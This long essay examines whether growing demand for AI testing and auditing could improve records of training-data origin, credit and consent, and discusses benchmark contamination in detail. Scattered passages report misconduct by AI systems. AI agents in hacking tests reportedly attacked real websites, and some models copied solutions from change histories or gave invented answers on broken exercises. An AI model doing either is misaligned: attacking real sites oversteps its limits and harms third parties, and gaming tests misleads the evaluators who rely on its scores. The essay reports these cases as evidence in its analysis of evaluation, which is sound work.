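# Can the demand for AI evaluation and auditing improve dataset provenance, attribution and consent?

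## How AI models got their data and how testing them became an industry

The large AI models behind chatbots learned mostly from text that software copied from the web. People had written that text for other readers. Developers rarely asked the writers for permission or credited them, and often kept poor records of what they had collected. Testing of the finished models has meanwhile grown into an industry, with government institutes, venture-funded companies and state laws governing auditors. A convincing test needs data of known origin, so some researchers think the demand for tests might pay for the kind of records that developers skipped when gathering training data. In an older way of building models, getting training data and testing the model were almost one problem, because the same group of people supplied both the training examples and the test.

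### From labelled examples to scraped text

The older method is supervised learning. Suppose a hospital wants software that spots pneumonia on chest X-rays. A team collects 10,000 images and pays radiologists to label each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", following written instructions. The team sets aside 2,000 images at random, trains the model on the other 8,000, and then tests it on the 2,000. If its answers match the radiologists' labels on 1,840 of them, its accuracy is 92%.

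That figure is meaningful because the same radiologists labelled both parts under the same instructions, and the images were split between them at random. The held-out images are therefore a fair sample of what the model would see if the hospital kept sending images from the same source. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent images, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here about 0.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 91% and 93%. If the hospital buys a new scanner next year, the team can ask the radiologists to label a few hundred new images and test the model again.

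Labelling was often poor work. Many projects hired anonymous gig workers through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and some systems learned from clicks or product ratings instead. But a team that commissioned labels knew what it had asked for and could ask for more.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a modern language model, needs no labels. The model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, and the text itself supplies the right answers. For example, the collection might include a textbook chapter on high blood pressure in pregnancy, written by a physician and posted on the publisher's website as a sample. Given the words "Magnesium sulfate lowers the risk of", the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The next word in the chapter is "seizures". The training program calculates a penalty equal to the negative logarithm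 of the probability the model gave that word, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next word. Between 2018 and 2020, a series of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, showed that enough of this training produces a system that can handle many tasks nobody trained it for.

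The web was a good source of training data because people had already organized and corrected so much of it. Wikipedia editors had argued over wording, moderators had sorted good answers from bad ones on question-and-answer sites, and reviewers had sent papers back for correction. AI developers could copy the results without contacting any of these people. Much of what they copied came through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that anyone can download.

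Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that developers bundled data from many places without tracking the original sources, the creators' intentions or the licensing status, and sometimes without checking the contents. Collections assembled from hundreds of smaller datasets lost the most information about origin, as compilers reused one another's files. The paper cites LAION-5B, among the most widely used collections for training image generators, which disappeared from the hosting site Hugging Face after reports that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse.

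Scraping also separated training data from test data. A developer can hold back some web pages, but those pages test only how well the model predicts web pages. A hospital can't use them to check whether a chatbot gives safe advice, because nobody marked them for that purpose, and the developer has no standing arrangement with the people who wrote them to order new, marked pages. Somebody therefore has to write the test separately, and its questions, or something close to them, may already be in the scraped text. Developers do pay people to write and grade answers for later stages of training, but they have never dealt with the writers of most of the text.

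### Evaluation, benchmarks and audits

Evaluation means measuring what a model does on chosen tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A benchmark for health chatbots might have 1,000 patient questions and a scoring guide in which physicians award points for, say, telling a user with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

In an audit, unlike an evaluation, an outside party checks a developer's claims or practices against a standard, using more than public information. If a company announces that its chatbot scored 80% on the health benchmark, an auditor could ask for the logs, find out which version of the model was tested, and check whether the company ran the test five times and published only the best result. A model can do well in an evaluation even if the company's announcement of the result would fail an audit. In Kahn's *Former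 OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, explains the purpose of audits by comparing them to safety testing for vacuum cleaners, where the buyer doesn't have to trust the maker about the battery because an independent laboratory has tested it against a safety standard.

Everyday usage blurs evaluation and auditing. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), for instance, describes AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems for the companies that make them. The difference matters for data because someone can evaluate a model with only access to the chatbot, while checking where the training text came from usually requires the developer's own files.

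### Provenance, attribution and consent

Suppose a web crawler, a program that copies pages automatically, saves the physician's chapter. Someone compiling a medical dataset takes it from the crawler's saved pages, a developer pretrains a model on the dataset, and a company builds a health chatbot on the model. When a pregnant user asks the chatbot about a drug, the chapter influences the answer.

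The chapter's *provenance* is its recorded history: who wrote it, where the crawler found it, on what terms the publisher had posted it, and how anyone has changed it since. Changes to a medical text can be serious, because a compiler who removes tables to get clean prose may also remove the doses. A developer who knows the edition can also leave the chapter out of training if it predates a change in the guidelines.

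*Attribution* means naming the people or organisations whose work a developer used. *Consent* is a person's informed agreement to a particular use of their work or personal data. Provenance, attribution and consent can each exist without the others.

- The developer keeps a perfect file on the chapter, down to the date of the download, and never shows it to anyone. Neither the chatbot nor any public document mentions the physician. The source is known and uncredited.
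- The developer publishes a list of 40,000 authors, with thanks. The physician is on it, was never asked, and would have said no.
- The physician agrees to the training but wants no public link to a chatbot that may give bad advice. That is consent without credit.
- The publisher sells the developer a licence, a legal grant of permission by whoever holds the rights. If the physician signed the copyright over years ago, the sale may be perfectly lawful, and the physician may learn of it from the news.

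Consent also covers only the use that was agreed to. A physician who lets students read her chapter online has not agreed to its use in a chatbot, and if she does agree to its use in training, that does not permit anyone to turn its case histories into test questions.

In practice, provenance tends to come before attribution and consent, because a developer cannot credit or ask a person it cannot identify. But knowing where data came from does not ensure either. Longpre and colleagues found that creators rarely receive credit for training data and rarely consent to its use, and they grouped artists' demands into compensation, control and credit. As of 2024, methods for removing the effect of particular data from a trained model often failed to remove all of it or damaged the model in other ways, so a developer may be unable to do this well for a physician who objects after training.

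### The growth of testing

Government testing of advanced AI is recent. In 2024, several governments linked their AI institutes in an international network. By July 2026 the network included nine countries and the European Union and had just completed its first guidance on good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, which represents Britain in the network. The network had also replaced "Safety Institutes" in its name with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for its institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

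The American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress may raise its budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill authorising $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but then withdrew it.

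Private money has moved faster. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became known for a public leaderboard on which users compare models' answers. It now sells evaluations. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent income scaled up to a full year, rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by the end of June, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Little of this business is auditing. Buyers pay largely to learn which model is better at coding or document analysis, which they would want to know even if nobody worried about safety.

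The organisations that focus on audits have less funding. Kahn reports that Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 with $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. The institute develops standards and argues for audits but does not conduct them itself.

Political interest in AI testing was already building in 2025, when two California bills, one on discriminatory decisions by AI and the other on catastrophic events, included testing requirements. It rose sharply in 2026, after AI agents undergoing hacking tests attacked real business and government websites and the heads of leading AI companies promised to let in outside evaluators. In September California passed two laws on AI auditors. The same month OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one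 that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nearly 30 countries backed a call for independent evaluations, Lost Coast Outpost reports, and about three in four Californians surveyed said the government should require tests of advanced models.

Testing has grown, but *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) calls current practice "strikingly thin", with much reliance on fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short trials that reveal little about how a system performs in use. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that safety claims for AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is an overstatement, since the British institute tests new systems itself, but the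 worry is reasonable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the auditor laws, says evaluators have told her that they are careful about what they say because they want to be let back in.

Researchers had proposed standard forms for describing a dataset by 2018, before most of these institutions existed. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, later traced the licences and lineage of existing datasets. But Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that developers had adopted such tools unevenly, that the tools often did not work together, and that no complete system for recording provenance existed.

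It is hard to say how much less money goes to this effort, because the sums above cover only testing and mix public research budgets with the sales of a commercial leaderboard. The difference in priority is easier to see. By October, more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's most trusted employees, including access to data. None of its five conditions requires a record of where the training data came from. At the June committee session that Roll Call describes, the testing centre got a bill with a budget line of $20 million a year, while documentation got a pilot programme to develop voluntary resources for describing AI models.

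## The argument that demand for testing can improve data records

Nick Vincent (2026), in *The AI "Evaluation Crisis" Is an Opportunity to Get Data Flow Right*, argues that AI developers will have to build the relationships with knowledgeable people that they skipped when they scraped the web. Vincent is a computer scientist who writes about the bargaining power of people whose data goes into AI. To claim that a chatbot is good at medicine, a company has to compare the chatbot's answers with the judgment of people who know medicine. It can't scrape that judgment, because nobody on the web has judged answers the chatbot has only just produced. So the company has to find physicians, check their credentials and pay them, which creates a record of who supplied the data. The company never made such a record for its pretraining text.

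In March 2025, Vincent's *Evaluation Data Leverage* suggested that knowledge workers could bargain over the work that companies need to test new models. He argued that pressure through training data was hard to plan because its strength depended on unsettled lawsuits, whereas every new product needs new judgments. Two months later, in *How do we know our AI output is good?*, he proposed that buyers might treat facts about data as a sign of quality. A company could advertise, for example, that scientists had put 10,000 hours into training and testing its model. That November, *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* treated consent, compensation and credit as separate problems, and gave leaked test questions as a reason for developers themselves to want clear rules on data.

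In April 2026 he joined these ideas in two posts. Testing had more money and attention than data documentation, so he proposed to start with records of tests and link them to signed records of training data, model outputs and later uses. His case depends on five premises, which he does not number:

1. Credible claims about a model need data of known origin.
2. Meeting that need makes developers keep records of who produced evaluation data and on what terms.
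3. Those records, and the formats and institutions behind them, will spread to training data.
4. Regulators, buyers, insurers or developers will want the records enough to pay for them.
5. Records give the people who made the data credit and a say.

### Reasons and doubts

A chatbot's medical score measures how closely its answers agree with a human standard, so the score means little if nobody knows who set that standard. The training data also matters, because the model may have already seen the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had seen the answer key. But testers may be able to get a credible score without a record of the training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls for publishing tests in a form that models cannot learn from. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for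 Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) agree that evaluation is at a crisis point and recommend competitions, which can use new and secret questions.

Hiring experts to make a test seems likely to produce records of who made it. Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale already find physicians, lawyers and scientists for AI developers, and a company that promises cardiologists has to know who they are. But it may keep those records private. The developer needs only an assurance that the reviewers were qualified, and the public may be told only how many there were.

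Vincent expects the habit to spread to training data because the same kind of work serves both purposes. *Evaluation Data Leverage* points out that whether a document is test material or training material depends only on how someone uses it. Vincent thinks the best tests of 2026 may be among the most valuable training documents of 2027, once they are too old to use as tests. But developers have opposite incentives in the two cases, because a list of physicians who tested a chatbot is good advertising and a list of the books that trained it may help a plaintiff. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers may rationally ignore a disclosure law if honest answers would expose them to larger claims under copyright or privacy law.

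Vincent thinks the money could come through regulation and purchasing rules, or from insurers, consumers and developers that want protection from copying. In January 2025, he suggested in *Live by the free-content-for-training sword* that a company could make a trustworthy data supply its selling point. He also hopes for help from people who forecast AI progress or use chatbots to simulate societies. He argues in *Two natural allies of a "Data Transparency" agenda* that both groups would do better work if they knew what the models had learned from. Experience with public buyers is discouraging. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) scored 39 forms in which vendors described their AI products for the public sector. Vendors did worst on training data and evaluation, where 22 of the 39 got one point out of three. Many left boxes blank or gave broken links, even in response to a direct question about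 their responsible-AI strategy.

The last step, from records to credit and a say, depends on people being able to use the records. Vincent hopes that visible work will give professional groups, which he calls data guilds, something to bargain with, but he concedes that visibility does not guarantee pay or power. In *Evaluation Data Leverage*, he expects large employers to monitor office workers closely and turn their ordinary work into test material. Workers usually have no rights to that material, so they would have no say in its use despite excellent records of their work.

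### The price of a thorough medical test

Vincent's estimate for testing a medical chatbot shows why he expects experts to have bargaining power. The test would cover 1,000 representative cases in each of 30 specialties, and ten physicians would independently review the chatbot's work on every case. At 30 minutes a review, that comes to 150,000 hours of physicians' time.

- 30 × 1,000 × 10 = 300,000 reviews
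- 300,000 × 0.5 hours = 150,000 physician-hours
- 150,000 hours × $200 = $30 million

Testing one version of one model once would cost $30 million, three times the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre. That figure excludes designing the test, settling disagreements, legal compliance and management. A company that released four versions a year and repeated the full test for each would spend $120 million a year.

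The hourly rate may be too low. *Metric Match* (2026) puts expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour, and at that rate for everyone the bill would be $75 million. The number of reviews, however, looks generous. Suppose the chatbot's true score varies from case to case with variance σ²_c, and physicians judging the same case differ with variance σ²_r. With *n* cases and *k* independent reviews of each, the standard error of the average score is

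√((σ²_c + σ²_r/*k*)/*n*).

If the two variances are equal, cutting the reviews from ten per case to three raises the standard error by only about 10% and lowers the cost to $9 million. Ten reviews per case are worth having if the aim is to find out where physicians disagree or whether a particular answer is dangerous, but a company that only wants an average for its launch announcement has little reason to buy that many.

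Software can reduce the hours much further. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a study by Croxford and colleagues in which AI graders cut the time needed to assess clinical material by 96%. If the same saving applied here, 6,000 hours would remain, costing $1.2 million. Some physicians would still be needed, since AI graders work best alongside human ones. Some expert-built tests cost far less. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports paying 38 experts a total of $48,700 to annotate and clean its data. That sum is not directly comparable with the $30 million, because it bought material for a reusable test rather than ten new opinions on every answer. But a developer that needs a respectable score can get one for far less than $30 million.

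I think Vincent's figure is what it costs to be thorough, and nobody has to pay that unless a customer or regulator insists. A high price benefits physicians, but it also makes replacing them with AI graders more attractive.

### Whether testing forces reform or only permits it

Vincent's stronger claim is that testing will bring back some degree of provenance whatever researchers and policymakers do. The weaker claim is that testing is a "foot in the door" that people who want better data practices can use if they act now. The summary of the late-April post *On healthy data flow in the AI age* in Vincent's index is closer to the weaker claim: the crisis "could force" a reckoning.

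Testing could force reform only if developers could not sell a model without a credible score, and could not get a credible score without good records. Vincent's own account of the market counts against the first condition. In *How do we know our AI output is good?* he guessed that brand and word of mouth influenced people more than benchmark charts, and saw a strong argument that benchmarks had so far had very little effect on market share. A hospital may well be stricter than someone who wants help with an email, but then the hospital's rules would be forcing the reform, not the testing itself.

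The weaker claim, that demand for testing gives buyers a chance to ask about training data if they choose to, is easier to defend. A hospital that already asks for test results before buying a chatbot could use the same contract to ask which medical sources were used in training and on what terms. It would already have the vendor's attention and perhaps an auditor who can understand the reply.

Testing could also make people less likely to ask where a model's training data came from. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that outside evaluations, which people worried about AI safety had championed, ended up helping AI companies. Its concern is the risk of human extinction, but something similar could happen with data. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, it said that 260 physicians had given feedback on the model's outputs more than 600,000 times. A customer impressed by those figures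 may not think to ask whose textbooks the model was trained on.

### From test questions to scraped text

In this argument, "data of known origin" can mean either evaluation data or training data. A physician's verdict on a chatbot's answer is evaluation data, and its origin matters because an unqualified person's verdict is of little use. A textbook chapter that a crawler copied years ago is training data. The reasoning about physicians, fees and hours applies only to the verdict, so it gives no reason to expect a record of the chapter's origin.

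Leaked test questions seem to connect the two, since a developer has to look into its training data to find them. But it can search for a question without knowing who wrote anything. Shen and colleagues worked out the least that a developer would have to disclose for each of several purposes, and the answers differ:

| Purpose | Least disclosure, according to Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Make sure that test material stayed out of training | How the developer processed the data |
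| Check whether particular test questions are in the training data | Answers to queries about whether a given text is there |
| Make sure that the developer followed copyright and licensing law | Licensing information |
| Choose a product whose data workers got fair pay | Who collected and labelled the data, and how the developer paid or credited them |

Queries about whether a dataset contains a given text are the most promising link between testing and authors' interests. Shen and colleagues list the same kind of access as the minimum for copyright protection. If a developer built a search tool so that test designers could look for their questions, a physician could use it to look for her chapter. She would learn whether the chapter was there, but not who had copied it or whether her publisher had agreed. Someone with access to the real data would also have to check that the tool's results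 were accurate.

New data is also easier to document than old data. A company that commissions a test today can record each physician's name and terms at almost no extra cost. For a chapter that a crawler copied in 2021, someone would have to trace it through the dataset's compiler to the publisher, then find the author and ask for permission. If she refused, the developer might be unable to undo the training.

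Developers cannot realistically start again with newly commissioned, documented training text. *Evaluation Data Leverage* puts the cost of commissioning a new training dataset for a language model at $11 trillion. It also estimates the cost of a very large test in which experts write reports on a tenth of the subjects in English Wikipedia, for comparison with an AI research tool's output. At five hours a report and $200 an hour, 700,000 reports would cost $700 million, or $1.4 billion with two experts on each. The training data would cost more than 15,000 times as much as the $700 million test. We can therefore infer very little about how developers will treat their training data from the fact that they can afford to document their tests.

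Old tests could still bring some documented material into training. If the 300,000 medical reviews averaged 300 words, they would add 90 million words, about one part in 100,000 of a ten-trillion-word collection. They might affect a model more than their small share suggests, because developers can use small amounts of expert material late in training to change how a model behaves. The physicians would have to agree to this second use, and it would not improve the documentation of the scraped chapter.

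### Blocking scrapers or rewarding records

Many people who object to scraping try to stop it. Websites block crawlers, publishers sue, and some artists alter their images so that models learn the wrong things from them. Vincent calls this data protection. It can create a market, because a developer that cannot copy the physician's chapter may have to buy it. But login pages keep out students as well as crawlers, and much of the work of data protection falls on the people it is meant to protect. A policy brief from King's College London points out that rights holders have to find everywhere their work appears online, deal with a different opt-out system on each site and pay for enforcement.

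Vincent would put more effort into making scraped text less valuable than text with a verified record. Text is hard to sell because any number of people can use the same copy and it is difficult to keep them out. A record of permission is easier to control. Under his scheme, the chapter could stay free to read. But a developer that wanted to tell hospitals it had trained on the current edition with the author's agreement would need a signed statement that an auditor could check. A rival that had copied the chapter without that agreement would have no right to make the claim. The publisher could give the statement to university researchers for free and charge companies for it.

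All this depends on buyers caring about the claim. Vincent accepts that many will choose the rival's chatbot if it is as good and costs less, although he thinks people who want health advice are partly paying for peace of mind. The developer also has to consider the rest of its data, because one signed chapter among millions of scraped pages invites questions about the others.

Vincent sees rewarding records as a complement to blocking, because a physician who expects her chapter to be scraped anyway has little reason to negotiate. In *AI labs could open source data protection*, he argued that if protective techniques benefit AI companies, they should benefit content creators too. The companies have an interest in data protection because rivals train on their models' outputs. In a made-up example from *Almost Everybody*, a developer is about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper copy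 of its model. New rules would stop the copying but cost the developer $2 billion in back payments for scraped data and $1 billion in new data costs, leaving it $2 billion better off. Vincent admits that a developer would prefer rules that protected its own outputs and let it keep taking other people's work for free.

### Similar ideas from other fields

Vincent's posts seem to have drawn no published reply, but others have independently reached parts of his view. Mushkani (2026) comes closest in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, a study of four projects in which residents and community groups helped build or assess AI for city planning. Mushkani found that the projects recorded people's contributions mostly in prose descriptions, which were rarely carried over to the next version of the system.

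Mushkani proposes a ledger of who took part, what they consented to and how they would be paid. For example, a workshop participant might complain that an image generator leaves wheelchair ramps out of pictures of public squares. The developer would turn the complaint into a test and run it on each new version, and the participant would earn credit for as long as the test remained useful. Representatives of the community could also ask the operator to pause a feature. Mushkani's proposal ties testing to credit and a say in the system more firmly than Vincent's does. His case is also easier, because the organisers have met the contributors, such as the 29 participants in one design workshop. He has checked that the record format works but has not yet tried the ledger in a running project.

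Another argument comes from computer security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency Supply and Demand Based Paths Toward AIBOMs* (2026) is about AI bills of materials, which list the components of an AI system, including its data and models. Like Vincent, the institute considers both who would supply such records and who would demand them, and it hopes the records will narrow the gap between what sellers and buyers know. But the institute is concerned with supply chain risk, and a security team may only need to know which dataset a model used and whether anyone has tampered with it, not who wrote the text.

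The idea that testing could bring credit to the makers of data is older than Vincent's posts. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommended that websites hosting test datasets give each one a permanent identifier and a ready-made citation, so that its creators get proper credit. The creators are usually the researchers who assembled the dataset. A physician whose case histories they used would get credit only if the dataset also recorded her contribution.

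## Evaluation: why a test score depends on the training data

A test score should predict how a model will do on questions it has not seen before, but it predicts badly if the model learned from the test questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines train-test overlap as the extent to which test data appears in the training data. Many researchers call this contamination, but Zhang and colleagues avoid the word because overlap can be harmless. Reading that magnesium sulfate lowers the risk of seizures could help a chatbot answer a patient's question, but memorizing that the answer to question 212 is C would not.

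### How overlap arises and what it does to a score

Test questions or their answers reach the training data in three ways. First, test designers often post their questions and answers on public sites such as GitHub, where crawlers copy them. Second, designers write questions from text that is already public. If someone bases an exam question on the physician's chapter about high blood pressure in pregnancy, training on the chapter exposes a model to the answer, even if the exam never goes online. Third, testing a model can reveal the questions to its developer. A hospital that tries 500 private questions on a chatbot sends them to the developer, who may store them and train the next model on them.

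Suppose 100 of the hospital's 500 questions were in the training data. The chatbot answers 95% of those correctly and 60% of the rest.

- 100 × 0.95 = 95 correct answers to seen questions
- 400 × 0.60 = 240 correct answers to unseen questions
- (95 + 240) / 500 = 67%

The reported score is 67%, but on new questions the hospital should expect about 60%. If *f* is the share of questions seen in training, *s* the accuracy on those and *u* the accuracy on the others, the reported score is

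*u* + *f*(*s* − *u*),

so overlap adds *f*(*s* − *u*), here seven points. A longer test doesn't help. The random error on 500 questions is about 2.2 points and shrinks as the test grows, while the seven points stay. A rival chatbot with no overlap and a true score of 64% would come second. The calculation assumes that the seen questions are no easier than the others, which may be wrong, since well-known questions are the likeliest to be online.

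A buyer who knows only the overall score and the share of seen questions can still work out the chatbot's minimum score on unseen questions. Even if the chatbot got all 100 seen questions right, it must have answered 235 of the other 400 correctly, or 58.75%. With an overlap of 1% instead of 20%, the minimum would be 66.7%. So if the reported overlap is low and accurate, seen questions can't have raised the overall score by much. When the overlap is high, the buyer needs separate scores for seen and unseen questions.

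The figure's accuracy depends on how the developer searched. The usual method is string matching, in which a program checks whether any run of, say, 13 consecutive words in a test question also appears in the training data. This produces some false positives. In The Pile, a public training collection, Zhang and colleagues found matches that were only the letters of the alphabet in order. String matching also misses translations, summaries and paraphrases of test questions.

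*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines these reworded duplicates. The training data of OLMo 3, an open model, contains exact copies of at least half of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test. It also contains reworded equivalents of at least 78% of the problems in a test from the programming site Codeforces. The paper's hypothesis is that scores on reasoning tests have risen partly because training collections are now large enough to contain close matches for many of the questions. If that is right, a developer could honestly report almost no overlap and still have an inflated score. Such duplicates cannot fully explain progress, because models now solve problems that had no published answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best earlier bound was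 240.

### What developers disclosed in 2024

Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, counting only results published before September 2024. A model passed if its training data was public, or if its developer had published a meaningful figure for the overlap between that data and the public tests it reported, with a clear account of the method.

Nine models passed. Four of them (Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2) had open training data. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer had published analyses for four more, and Apple had described how it filtered test material out before training. The paper's text says 23 models failed, but its list has 21. Twenty of those came with no analysis. For the other, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google had published some analysis but too little about its method.

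Passing did not make a score trustworthy, because the survey did not judge the quality of anyone's method. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed, although one of OpenAI's best-known claims about it had already been discredited. OpenAI had reported strong results on Codeforces problems and said there was no contamination, but GPT-4 then turned out to solve ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones.

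The researchers wrote to every developer that had failed, inviting it to object or publish more, and got new information about three models. They also proposed that all developers calculate overlap with the same tests and software, so that the figures could be compared. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the plan stalled for lack of incentives. This casts doubt on the idea that the need for credible scores will produce records, because all 30 developers were publishing scores at the time and most evidently felt no pressure to explain them.

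### What developers disclose now

The best disclosures of 2026 are far more detailed. In April, Anthropic gave contamination its own section in the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had searched its pretraining data for CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts in scientific papers, and found most of the question-answer pairs. It then rewrote 100 items to change the correct answer, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. The model did better on the rewritten items than on the originals, so Anthropic concluded that memorised answers had contributed little. In the formula above, *f* was over a half but *s* − *u* was close to zero. The check would not detect any benefit from training on the papers the charts came from.

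Other tests were harder to correct for contamination. Anthropic left out the score for MMMU-Pro, a test built from exam and textbook material, because many of its images were in the training data and Anthropic could not write equivalent replacements for enough of the questions. For BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, Anthropic removed the model's search tools to see what it could answer without them. The model got 24.0% right, against 86.9% with tools. Some of the correct answers without tools came from long chains of reasoning, so Anthropic considered 15.1%, the figure for short responses, a better upper limit on memorisation.

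Five months later, much of this information was missing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on contamination and describes the training data only as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Mythos 5.1 scored 91% on ArXivMath, whose organisers take new problems every month from recent mathematics papers. The problems came from June 2026, and the model's training data also runs to June. Anthropic acknowledged that the two might overlap and wrote, "We have not verified this".

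OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra the same week. Six days later, the company amended the card to clarify which of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) it had built after training, according to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). No common standard requires either company to report the same things from one release to the next.

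### The fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug report from an open-source project. The model gets the report and the project's code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier version. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to stop too (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

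One reason was overlap. OpenAI had GPT-5 try to draw memorised material out of its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's description, the original repair and the hidden tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. All three models sometimes reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the task. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the repair, including line numbers. OpenAI published examples but no figure for the share of tasks affected, so nobody can use the formula to correct old scores.

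The other reason was faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. A good programmer would fail such a task, but overlap between the test and the training data could let a model pass it from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model referred to the software version that had introduced a setting the hidden tests required.

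In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on the same test, failing only about 30 tasks. If OpenAI was right about the 82 flawed tasks, the model must have solved at least 50 of them. Anthropic used a detector to compare the model's solutions with the original repairs and removed the suspicious tasks. At the detector's main setting, this removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench tests and narrowed the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, though it noted that the results were consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks. The check is good evidence that the new model is better than the old one, but weaker evidence that either model's score reflects its ability.

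Security tests have had the same problem. In 2025 Anthropic announced a large improvement in its models' ability to solve capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver hacks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Zhang and colleagues report that the research group Transluce found Claude 3.5 appeared to solve broken exercises by giving memorised or invented answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then retracted the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The reason this time was broken tasks rather than overlap with training data. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent check of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable unless a model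 could guess, or had memorised, what the project's maintainers wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories during the test.

These failures count against a simple version of the claim that credible scores need data of known origin. The tasks in both benchmarks came from software projects with a public history of every change, so their origin was unusually well recorded. That record helped OpenAI's engineers find the flaws but did not prevent them, and the models had memorised the same public history.

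### Keeping the test out of the training data

A developer could object that it doesn't need to disclose anything about its training data, because testers can protect their questions instead. Testers have three main ways to do this.

The simplest safeguard against training on test questions is a private test set, where the tester keeps the questions and publishes only the scores. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to disclose that it had trained the model on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, as well as on the training questions. This would normally make a score worthless, but the reported scores remained useful because they came from a semi-private set on which Anthropic had not trained.

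Keeping a test private makes it harder for outsiders to check. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, OpenAI's engineers could not have read its tasks, and a private test with as many flaws might stay in use for years. The tester also has to send the questions to the developer's model. A contract can limit what the developer does with them, and OpenAI offers to retain none of the data of eligible business customers, but the tester usually has to trust that the developer has complied.

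New questions avoid some of these problems. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that models had learned about the older flaws in training, so it built another version from flaws found between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

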